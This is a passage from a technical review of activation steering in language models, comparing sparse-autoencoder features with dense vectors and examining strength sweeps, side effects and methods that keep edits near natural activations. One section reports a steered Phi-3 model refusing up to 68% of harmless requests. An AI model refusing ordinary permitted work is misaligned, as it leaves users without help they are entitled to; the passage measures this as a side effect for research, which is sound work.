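$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct predictions, false alarms and misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The weight $w$ adjusts each tag's score to what it would be if the tag's share were $\pi_0$, so that rare and common tags are comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, a false alarm then counts about ten times as much as a miss. They prefer this heavy weight on false alarms because users often leave out tags for topics a post mentions only briefly, so many apparent false alarms are really missing tags. The weight favours features that are active mostly on posts where the topic is central.

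They considered only tags with at least 50 posts and features with an output score of at least 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches between tags and features in each forum. They then clamped each feature in Gemma-2-9B, at layer 17 or layer 32, and added the error term back. For each match, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, choosing the strength on some of the instructions and scoring it on the others.

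Features from several forums scored about as well as the LoRA reference from *AxBench* (0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31), roughly three to four times the published scores for SAE features in the same model. Prompting still scored higher, and LoReFT had also clearly outperformed LoRA in the original benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen developed the method on seven forums at layer 32 and held out layer 17 and the other four forums, so the result doesn't seem to come from tuning the method to the test data. But they did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method.

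Odd replies can still score highly. In one case, a user asked for names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. With a dinosaur feature turned up, the model suggested names such as "Dino Academy" and "Fossil Hunters" for "your dinosaur-themed YouTube channel". The judge gave the reply full marks for concept and relevance to the instruction, and it scored 1.5 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

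### What produced the improvement?

Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for every concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe the original benchmark as using one strength for all features and list per-feature tuning as a difference in their own study. The newer study based each choice on more instructions, which makes the choice less noisy. But its control group, 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, scored about as badly as SAE features had in the original benchmark, so a better choice of strength can't explain most of the gain.

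Sparsity doesn't explain it either. The main experiments used very sparse SAEs, with an L0 of about 10, while the Neuronpedia labels are for less sparse ones. In an ablation, switching to less sparse SAEs made little difference to steering. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that interpretability and steering were most closely related in the sparsest SAEs. The two results are compatible because that relationship can weaken without the average steering score falling.

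Dropping the output-score requirement also had only a modest effect. This is surprising given the results of Arad and colleagues, but their largest gain came from a threshold of 0.1, a hundred times higher than the one in this study. Matching features to tags may also have already removed many of the poor features that the requirement filters out.

The most informative ablation kept the original Neuronpedia labels and compared the features selected by the new method with random ones. The selected features steered better, even without the output score, so some of the gain came from using different features and not only from describing them more accurately.

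This method selects concepts as well as features. It searches all the features and all the tags in a forum and keeps the 50 best-matching pairs, so it tests concepts that the SAE already represents well. These concepts are also common topics with short names, and prompting scored higher on them too, which suggests that they are easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between SAE steering and prompting in the concept rating nearly closed, which an easier set of concepts would not fully explain. This is reasonable, but the gap would also shrink if prompting were already close to the maximum rating of 2.

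Their results show that some SAE features steer well, but not how well an SAE can steer towards a concept chosen in advance. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports a much worse result on ten concepts, several of them niche. Only one concept, "JSON references", got an overall score above zero with SAE features at any of the seven strengths tested. HARP, the paper's own retrieval-based method, averaged 0.20. Its concept rating reached 0.78 when the strength was chosen for that rating alone, so it could usually produce the concept but often spoiled the reply.

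The comparison with dense steering is still missing. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their concepts but copied the scores for difference of means, ReFT-r1 and LoRA from *AxBench*, which used other concepts and layers. Difference of means might score higher on the easier concepts too. This would have been simple to test, because the same posts, with and without a tag, provide the examples needed to compute a vector. There are also newer dense methods, such as the one in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which is designed to imitate the effect of a prompt and was tested at layer 20 of both Gemma models.

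### Mathematics and formatting

Some comparisons avoid model judges by using tasks whose answers a program can check. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compares a single SAE feature with a mean-difference vector on math word problems and formatting instructions.

To find a feature for reasoning, Xie recorded the most active features on the last token of each prompt, with and without worked examples in front of the question. Features that were common only with the examples became candidates. Adding the chosen feature's direction at constant strength made the model repeat a word such as "Since", so Xie let the strength fall with each new token $t$:

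$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k$$

The strength $\alpha$ started at several hundred and dropped to about 1 after eight or nine tokens. The table gives the percentage of outputs from the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B that contained the right answer. GSM8K and SVAMP are sets of school-level problems.

| Method | GSM8K, 2B | GSM8K, 9B | SVAMP, 2B | SVAMP, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
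| No steering | 5.8 | 22.4 | 39.7 | 64.7 |
| Mean difference | 13.0 | 58.7 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| Adding "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 16.4 | 58.2 | 42.3 | 57.4 |
| SAE feature | 18.9 | 52.2 | 43.5 | 70.8 |
| Adding "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 18.4 | 51.6 | 44.2 | 68.3 |
| Eight worked examples | 27.3 | 69.7 | 48.5 | 80.6 |

The SAE feature beat the mean difference in seven of eight comparisons, including those on two further problem sets. But adding one word to the prompt worked about as well as the SAE feature, with scores within 0.7 percentage points in seven cases and 2.5 points apart in the eighth. Because the edit is strong only for the first few tokens, it seems to work mainly by changing how the answer begins. The experiment may therefore show that "Since" is a better opening than "If" for the smaller model, rather than that SAE features capture reasoning better than dense vectors do.

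Which method did better at formatting depended on the instruction. Xie steered the instruction-tuned 9B model without telling it the required format. For JSON, the mean difference succeeded in 98% of cases and the best SAE feature in 44%. For lowercase text, the mean difference was only slightly ahead, at 96% to 92%. For uppercase text, the SAE feature did better, at 82% to 66%.

The uppercase feature's label describes rules and conditions in user agreements, which often contain passages in capitals, so a search of the labels for "uppercase" would have missed it. SAE steering failed for instructions to include a particular word, because nearly the same features were active with and without the instruction. Steering with a single feature can control a format only if the SAE has a feature for it, whereas a mean difference can combine whatever directions distinguish the two sets of prompts.

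### Combining many features

Steering with many features at once could remove this limitation. Liu and colleagues add up hundreds of decoder directions, each weighted by the feature's average value. As described earlier, their method takes features from a statistical ranking and adds others with similar decoder directions. This neighbour-integrated feature selection (NIFS) reduces the weight of each added neighbour $i$:

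$$\bar{z}_i' = \bar{z}_i \cdot \max_{j\in C}\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $\bar{z}_i$ is the neighbour's original weight and $C$ is the core set of features taken directly from the ranking.

Liu and colleagues tested NIFS with four rankings on three tasks: using information in the prompt that conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, controlling sentiment, and avoiding toxic text. The table gives success rates in percent, using the best of the four rankings in each case.

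| Model and task | No steering | CAA | Probe | Best SAE ranking | Best with NIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflict | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflict | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 59.8 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
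| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 73.8 | 75.5 |

The SAE methods beat both dense baselines on five of the six rows and tied with CAA on the other. The margin was large for sentiment in Llama 2 and mostly modest elsewhere. Picking the best of four rankings after seeing the results biases the comparison toward the SAE methods, but on Llama 2 toxicity, for example, all four beat both dense baselines. Adding NIFS changed the fluency measure little, though that measure is based on short word sequences and wouldn't detect a fluent reply that fails to address the prompt.

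Most of the advantage over dense steering was present before NIFS added neighbours, but the neighbours seem to help a little. In an ablation on toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, ranking features by difference of means gave a success rate of 68.6%, and adding neighbours with NIFS raised this to 70.2%. Replacing the neighbours with random features from the same pool gave 67.0%, and using ten times as many top-ranked features gave 66.2%.

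The neighbours are sometimes easy to interpret. For a feature about strong frustration or anger, NIFS added one for profanity, but for a feature about medical test results, it added one for punctuation that marks a pause. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't do much when the ranking starts from irrelevant features.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas tested more directly whether sparse features help, by running a similar optimisation with and without them. They steered a Phi model towards categories of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts learning tasks by the kind of thinking they require. Sparse features gave slightly higher overall scores for "Understand" (0.950 against 0.907) and "Apply" (0.701 against 0.676). The difference was larger for "Remember" (0.349 against 0.237), but CAA scored higher than both, at 0.503.

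These scores are not comparable with those in *AxBench*, because Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas average the ratings before taking the harmonic mean. CAA's average concept rating for "Remember" was 0.203, so its overall score could not have exceeded 0.305 if each response had been scored separately.

### Scores without distances

None of these benchmarks measures how far the edited activations are from natural ones. A low score could therefore result from a poor direction or from an edit that went too far, and a high score doesn't show that the activation was natural.

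Benchmarks that choose the best strength for each method compare finished outputs fairly, but the chosen edits can differ greatly in length. If an SAE feature needs an edit three times as long as a dense vector's to get the same score, the two methods tie.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) includes a control that helps separate the effects of an edit's size and direction. For each instruction, a judge sees three replies in random order: one from the unsteered model, one steered with an SAE feature and one steered with a random vector of the same length. If both edits ruin the text, their size is enough to explain the damage, but if only the feature edit does, its direction matters. The mixtures of real activations that Lee and Heimersheim used would be a stricter control than random vectors. Recording each edit's distance from natural activations would also show whether the methods with the best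 scores stay closest to them.

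## Strength sweeps: concept gained, competence lost

In a strength sweep, researchers apply the same edit at many strengths and record both the intended effect and the damage. Judges' ratings are coarse for this purpose, so *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own probabilities instead.

### Preference and utility

For each prompt, Xu and colleagues take two prepared answers that differ in the concept, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. If the steered model gives these answers probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then:

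$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1-P_+-P_-}$$

Preference measures which of two answers the model favours. Utility measures the two answers' combined probability, on the reasoning that a model starting to produce nonsense will give little to either. Separating the two measures assumes that steering can change the model's preference without changing its ability to do the task. In that case, steering only moves probability from one answer to the other, as in the second row of this invented example.

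| Steering | $P_+$ | $P_-$ | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.06 | −1.10 | −2.44 |
| Moderate | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.10 | −2.44 |
| Excessive | 0.03 | 0.001 | 3.40 | −3.44 |

Preference is highest in the last row, even though the favourable review is only half as likely as with moderate steering, because the probability of the unfavourable review has fallen by a larger factor.

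Utility counts only two particular answers, so it falls if steering moves probability from the unfavourable review to other well-written favourable ones, even though nothing has gone wrong. When the two answers differ in length, Xu and colleagues sometimes use the average loss per token instead of the total. The two "probabilities" can then add up to more than 1, which leaves utility undefined.

### The shape of the curves

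Xu and colleagues swept the steering multiplier $m$ in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their data covered psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from *AxBench*. They compared steering vectors with LoRA and with direct changes to a weight matrix. The same multiplier can scale all three, since a weight change $\Delta W$ scaled by $m$ also adds a term, $m\,\Delta W h$, to the activation.

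The curves had similar shapes for all three kinds of edit. Preference rose almost linearly at first, then bent and flattened out. Utility was highest near $m=0$ and fell in both directions before levelling off. In some cases, a very small edit raised utility slightly.

To explain these shapes, Xu and colleagues assume that later layers handle an activation less reliably the further it lies from the activation manifold. They call this reliability validity. For positive $m$, they model it as:

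$$D(m) = \left(1+\frac{(m-m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}$$

Here $m_+$ is the point where the steering line is supposed to meet the manifold, $L_+$ sets how far the edit can go before validity drops, and $p_+$ sets how steeply it drops. Negative $m$ has its own three constants. With $m_+=0$, $L_+=25$ and $p_+=1$, for example, validity is 0.5 at $m=5$ and 0.1 at $m=15$. The two measures then follow:

$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m+\beta)\,D_p(m)+b_p, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta_u\,D_u(m)+b_u$$

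Steering raises preference through the term $\alpha m$, while validity decay works against it. Utility has no such term, so it only decays.

The formulas fit well, with $R^2$ (the share of the variation a formula explains) averaging between 0.94 and 0.99 for preference and at least 0.98 for utility over the three datasets. This is consistent with activations leaving the manifold, but Xu and colleagues inferred the activations' distance from the manifold using the same decline that the distance is supposed to explain, and never measured it.

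The formulas are also flexible. The preference formula has nine constants when it covers both directions. For large $m$ it scales roughly as $m^{1-2p}$, so it can keep rising, level off (at $p=\tfrac12$) or fall, depending on $p$. Xu and colleagues refitted the constants to the test data instead of using the old ones to predict the new curves. A stricter test would also make preference and utility share one decay function, since the same departure from the manifold is supposed to cause both declines.

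### Repetition without a manifold

Normalisation alone could produce the flat stage, because once the added vector dominates the rescaled activation, more steering hardly changes it.

The collapse into repetition may not require malfunctioning layers either. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model in which a single matrix converts the steered activation straight into token scores. They assumed that the model had learned its training probabilities perfectly and steered it with a difference of means. Under these assumptions, the probability of token $z$ at strength $\alpha$ is:

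$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{p_z(0)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_{z'}(0)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

$M(z)$ is the average log probability of $z$ after texts with the concept, minus its average after texts without it. A token's probability rises as long as its $M$ is above the current average over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. But steering keeps raising that average, so most tokens rise, peak and then decline. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ rise throughout. Suppose there are just three tokens:

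| Token | $M$ | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=3$ | $\alpha=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated word | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Related word | 1 | 9% | 31.5% | 26.8% | 5.7% |
| Most typical word | 2 | 1% | 25.9% | 59.8% | 93.9% |

At strength 2, the concept appears often and the model's word choice still varies, but at strength 5 the model would write the same word almost every time. This model has no layers after the steered one, so the repetition can't come from later layers mishandling an unfamiliar activation.

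Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted patterns in eleven real language models. Real models have later layers, which may well add damage of their own, but repetitive text alone doesn't show that an edit has gone off-manifold. The theory also predicts that the peaks depend on context, so a strength that suits one prompt can be too weak or too strong for another.

### Training for both goals

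Xu and colleagues used their two measures to design a training objective called SPLIT. With $\mathcal{L}_+=-\log P_+$ and $\mathcal{L}_-=-\log P_-$, it minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_+\mathcal{L}_+ + \lambda_-\mathcal{L}_- + \gamma\max\bigl(0,\;\theta-(\mathcal{L}_--\mathcal{L}_+)\bigr)$$

The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The difference $\mathcal{L}_--\mathcal{L}_+$ is the preference, so the last term raises the preference until it reaches the margin $\theta$ and then has no effect.

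The table shows results for steering vectors on the *AxBench* concepts, scored on that benchmark's scale of 0 to 2. RePS is an earlier objective that also learns from preferences between answers.

| Vector | Gemma, concept | Gemma, overall | Qwen, concept | Qwen, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Difference of means | 1.16 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Supervised training | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
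| RePS | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.74 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.85 | 1.65 | 1.81 | 1.65 |

SPLIT clearly beat the difference of means, but its lead over RePS was small. With LoRA and direct weight changes in Gemma, RePS had a slightly higher overall score. Each average covers only 80 test prompts, and Xu and colleagues describe some of the improvements as incremental. SPLIT's success shows that training can find a vector with a better trade-off than the difference of means, but it doesn't test the manifold explanation, because SPLIT has no penalty for distance from natural activations.

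Another option is to train the whole model for steering. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained from scratch with a separate encoder for control signals. During training, the encoder received groups of SAE features describing the upcoming text, so the model learned to use them for prediction. Users steer the trained model by changing these inputs instead of editing activations. The paper reports stronger steering than with prompts or activation edits on a comparable open model, with no loss of fluency. This would fit the explanation that ordinary steering does damage because later layers never trained on edited activations, but the two models also differ in other ways.

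### Sweeps of sparse autoencoder features

The sweeps by Xu and colleagues did not include SAE features. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested whether turning up a single feature could make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They picked the feature that most reliably increased refusals from those active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They then clamped it to various values and added the SAE's reconstruction error back.

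The table compares two of these values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety first. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 29.4 |
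| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| GSM8K (maths) accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

The last step, raising the value from 10 to 12, caused by far the largest losses. It increased refusals of harmful requests by about 5 percentage points but reduced scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. Random guessing among MMLU's four options would score 25%.

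O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the steered model refusing a benchmark question, so its lower scores come from wrong answers. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other. The SAE's reconstruction error can't explain this, because adding the error term back cancels it. That leaves the shift along the feature's direction, which clamping applies to maths problems as well as to requests for weapons.

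O'Brien and colleagues found that turning up a feature for Western philosophy could lower accuracy even more than turning up a refusal feature, so the damage is not specific to refusal. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The researchers suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities. Testing a random vector of the same length would have helped to show whether the damage came from the size of the edit or from these two directions.

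The pattern also held in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 80%, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 79% to 61%. One proposed remedy is to steer only when a classifier flags the prompt. This would leave most harmless prompts unsteered but wouldn't make the edit itself less damaging.

### Side effects inside the safe range

A few weeks before that study, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported a sweep of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet, with steering factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. A test of biomedical questions gave similar results.

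All 29 features had the same safe range. If a given factor produces an edit of similar size for every feature, this suggests that the loss of accuracy depends more on the edit's size than on its direction.

Steering had unintended effects even within the safe range. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10%, though its label might suggest a decrease, and increased age bias by 13%. Steering with a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. Stable accuracy therefore does not guarantee that steering changed only what was intended. These side effects could come from real associations between concepts in the model, in which case keeping activations natural would not remove them.

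Some side effects were welcome. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in many categories, including age bias by 17%, while accuracy on the bias test stayed steady. However, Anthropic estimated each answer probability from only ten samples, so small effects are uncertain. In preliminary tests, prompts could shift political answers about as selectively as feature steering did.

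### A narrow range in an open model

A later attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15. Weak edits had no visible effect. The best results came when the added vector was about half as long as a typical activation, or about twice the feature's highest observed value. At higher strengths, fluency collapsed and the concept rating fell too, because the model wrote strings such as "E E E E" that no longer mentioned the tower.

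The range of useful strengths was narrow and varied with the prompt. At strength 8, the model's answer to "Who are you?" described it as a large metal structure, but its business ideas did not clearly mention the tower. At strength 11, the business ideas included the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became gibberish. Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict this dependence on context.

At the best single strength, steering scored 0.44 out of 2 overall on 400 prompts, compared with 1.67 for prompting the model to refer to the tower. Clamping the feature instead of adding a fixed vector brought in the concept more often without lowering the other ratings. A mild penalty on repeated tokens, combined with less random sampling, made the text more fluent. The penalty affects word choice but doesn't change the steering edit, so some of the lost fluency could be recovered without moving activations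 closer to natural ones.

### Predicting how much strength a feature needs

Sweeps are expensive, since researchers have to generate and rate text at every strength for every feature. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether an SAE's weights alone can indicate which features need strong edits. They define a feature's steering cost as the smallest strength that raises the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by at least 10 percentage points:

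$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha,f)-B(0)\ge 0.10\}$$

Here $B$ is the refusal rate. The main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. For features that reached the threshold, the table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and the steering strength needed to reach it. A negative value means features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less strength.

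| Model | Layer | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | about 0 |

Even where the correlation was strong, neighbour density predicted the order of the features but not the strength each one needed. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of the 100 features did not reach the threshold at any strength tested.

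Khan and colleagues attribute the relation to interference between overlapping directions, which helps steering if a feature's neighbours also promote refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of the easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of the other features. But the study selected its features for their connection with refusal, so crowding may be less useful for a concept whose neighbours mean something else.

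A feature could also have a low steering cost even if many of its responses were unreadable, because Khan and colleagues removed collapsed responses (about 24% at layer 20) before calculating the refusal rate. They did not measure side effects either, so a low steering cost doesn't mean that steering did little damage.

### Predicting side effects

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured side effects in two ways, stability and collateral spread, for 300 features in each of four models. Stability is the average absolute cosine between a feature's effect on the token scores in one context and its average effect over all contexts. It is low if the same edit has different effects in different contexts. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the token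 scores.

Duan then predicted these measures from information available before steering. This included how crowded the decoder directions are, how often features are active together, and how strongly a feature's direction would change the token scores if it were read out directly. To test the method, Duan ranked features that were not used to fit the predictor, then steered on new texts with those ranked cleanest and messiest.

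| Model | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral spread, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 vs 0.281 |

The predictions helped with both measures only in GPT-2 small, the oldest of the four models. In Llama, the features selected using the predictions had about a quarter less collateral spread but were no more stable. Stability was low in both larger models even for the features rated clean, so the same edit changed the token scores quite differently from one text to the next.

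The best predictor also varied between models. In GPT-2 small it was crowding, and features in crowded neighbourhoods disturbed more of the later features. Together with the results of Khan and colleagues, this suggests that the features that are easiest to steer might also have the most side effects. But Duan steered every feature at the same strength, and a crowded feature may need less strength to produce its intended effect. A fair test would steer each feature just strongly enough to produce the same intended effect, then compare the side effects.

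Duan's main experiments used a single strength, $\alpha=1$, and edited only the last token. The reasoning behind the predictors assumes that effects grow in proportion to the edit, which holds best for small edits. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2 small, the advantage in stability persisted, but the advantage in collateral spread weakened. The predictions may therefore be least reliable at the high strengths where models lose competence.

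## Interventions designed to stay near natural activations

In strength sweeps, output quality falls as edits grow, but several mechanisms could cause the decline. If activations leaving the manifold cause it, bringing them back should restore quality without removing the concept. Several methods from 2026 can be used to test this, although they were mostly designed to improve steering. One repairs an edit after making it, and the others choose a path or length for the edit that should keep the activation natural throughout.

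### Repairing an edit with a diffusion model

The most general repair is the Generative Latent Prior (GLP) of Luo and colleagues, the diffusion model that reproduced real activations better than an SAE did in the tests described earlier. They trained it on a billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of a language model reading web text. During training, they mixed each standardised activation $z_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

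$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

The noise level $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). Given $t$ and the mixture $z_t$, the network learns to predict $\varepsilon - z_0$, the direction from the clean activation $z_0$ to the noise $\varepsilon$. A small step in the opposite direction makes the mixture slightly cleaner, and many such steps produce a realistic activation. The network processes one token's activation at a time, with no information about the surrounding text or the concept.

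The repair takes five steps:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation as usual.
2. Standardise the result, so that each coordinate has the mean and spread the network saw in training.
3. Mix it with an equal proportion of noise ($t = 0.5$).
4. Remove the noise in 20 steps.
5. Undo the standardisation and pass the activation to the next layer.

Luo and colleagues adapted this procedure from image editing, where it turns an unrealistic picture into a realistic one with similar content. Adding more noise lets the network correct more but also erases more of the original activation.

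A simplified case shows what the repair does to an edit. Suppose natural activations follow a normal distribution, and that along one of its principal axes they have a standard deviation of $s$ and the edit has length $a$. A perfect denoiser then leaves, on average,

$$a' = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+1}}\;a.$$

If natural activations vary a lot along the axis ($s=3$), about 95% of the edit remains. The share is 71% when $s=1$ and 10% when $s=0.1$. The repair therefore keeps most of the movement along directions in which activations naturally vary and removes most of the rest. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so the GLP can also make corrections that depend on where the activation is.

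### Results for sparse and dense edits

Luo and colleagues first applied the repair to 500 randomly chosen SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, with five instructions per feature. The edits ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the length of an average activation. A model judge rated concept and fluency from 0 to 2, and the repair improved the trade-off between them.

The examples are less impressive than this might suggest. In one, the feature is labeled "specific proper nouns and significant dates", and the prompt asks for the solution to a cubic equation. Ordinary steering produced a lettered list of number pairs. With the repair, the model wrote an invented history of a "supercomputer equation", starting in 1983. The second output has more names and dates but no solution, and the test did not rate whether the model followed the instruction. At the strengths shown, the fluency scores were 0.56 without the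 repair and 0.65 with it, so both texts were still far from normal quality.

The repair also improved two kinds of dense steering. Persona vectors are dense vectors for character traits, and Luo and colleagues tested three (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) in the instruction-tuned model. The repair moved the frontier outwards for all three, even though they trained the GLP on the base model's activations.

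For sentiment, they used a difference of means to steer the base model's continuations of 1,000 neutral sentence openings. They rated sentiment with a separate classifier and measured fluency by the language model's own probabilities. The repair again gave a better trade-off between the two, for both positive and negative sentiment. In one example, from two settings with the same average fluency score, ordinary steering continued "as a young child," by repeating "I was a very good student", while the repaired version wrote about being fascinated by a story. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so this fluency measure probably understates the improvement.

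The quality of the diffusion model mattered too. Using Llama 1B, Luo and colleagues trained GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters and related their loss to the training compute $C$, in floating-point operations:

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169}$$

Under this formula, 60 times as much compute halves the gap between the loss and its floor of 0.52. Sentiment steering improved as the loss fell, and the concept and fluency ratings both rose. The averages cover only edits at least as long as a typical activation. The repair helped most on these edits, which fits the off-manifold explanation, since smaller edits leave less to repair.

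These tests don't show whether sparse or dense edits benefit more, because they used different prompts and scoring methods for the SAE features, persona vectors and sentiment vectors, and a different version of the model for the persona vectors.

### Is the repaired edit just a weaker one?

A weaker edit usually gives more fluent text, so the repair could improve fluency simply by undoing part of the steering. The examples that Luo and colleagues matched for fluency suggest that it does undo some. The repaired edit had a coefficient of 3.0 for persona and 1.6 for sentiment, compared with 2.0 and 1.2 for the ordinary edit.

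But weakening every edit by the same factor is equivalent to choosing a smaller coefficient, which trades concept for fluency along the old frontier and can't move the frontier outwards. So uniform weakening can't explain higher fluency at the same concept score. The scaling results are also evidence against it, because a better GLP raised both ratings, whereas weakening should lower the concept rating.

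Uneven weakening is harder to rule out. A steering vector contains directions unrelated to the concept, and the repair may remove some of them because activations rarely vary along them. A much simpler linear filter based on the covariance of natural activations might then work nearly as well. The repair could also weaken the edit more on some tokens than on others. In both cases the frontier would move outwards mainly because the edit had become more selective.

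Fresh noise at every token is another possible cause, since it may stop the model from repeating a phrase such as "I was a very good student". A useful control would replace the GLP with the linear filter and keep the noise. If the GLP still did better at the same concept score, the detailed shape of the natural region would have to matter.

Luo and colleagues also do not report how far the repaired edits are from natural activations. They infer from how they trained the GLP and the quality of its samples that the repair returns activations to the manifold. They suggest that the GLP's loss could flag unusual activations, which would give future steering experiments a way to measure this distance.

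Even if the repair made every activation natural, the text might still be damaged. The GLP treats each token separately, so it could produce an activation that is natural in some context but wrong in the current one. The added noise also erases some information about the context. Luo and colleagues suggest that giving the network the noise-free activation as well could reduce this loss. The low fluency that remains after the repair could come from this lost information, an incomplete return to the manifold, or a poor steering direction.

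### Steering along a curve

If researchers know the shape of a concept's manifold, they can design interventions that stay on it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tests this with the activation and output curves described earlier, which were fitted to Llama 3.1 8B's responses to simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages.

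To steer from Monday to Thursday, the researchers compared two paths between the average activations $h_0$ and $h_1$:

$$\text{straight: } (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \text{curved: } s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

Here $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the two days' positions along the curve, and $s$ converts a position into an activation. For each of 50 points on each path, the researchers replaced the activation of the prompt's last token with the activation at that point and recorded the model's probability for each day.

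Along the curve, the probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday, whereas along the straight path it jumped between days that aren't adjacent. On some tasks, near the middle of the straight path, the combined probability of unrelated tokens was higher than that of any single answer.

To measure this, the researchers defined naturalness energy, the total distance between the steered outputs and the curve of natural outputs:

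$$E = \int_0^1 \min_{q}\left[-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\right]dt$$

In this formula, $p(t)$ is the steered output distribution at point $t$, and $q$ ranges over distributions on the natural curve. The sum inside the logarithm is the overlap between $p(t)$ and $q$, which is 1 when the two are identical. In practice, the researchers add up the distances at the 50 points. The table also shows how strongly each kind of activation distance correlates with distance along the output curve.

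| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight | Energy, along curve | Energy, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

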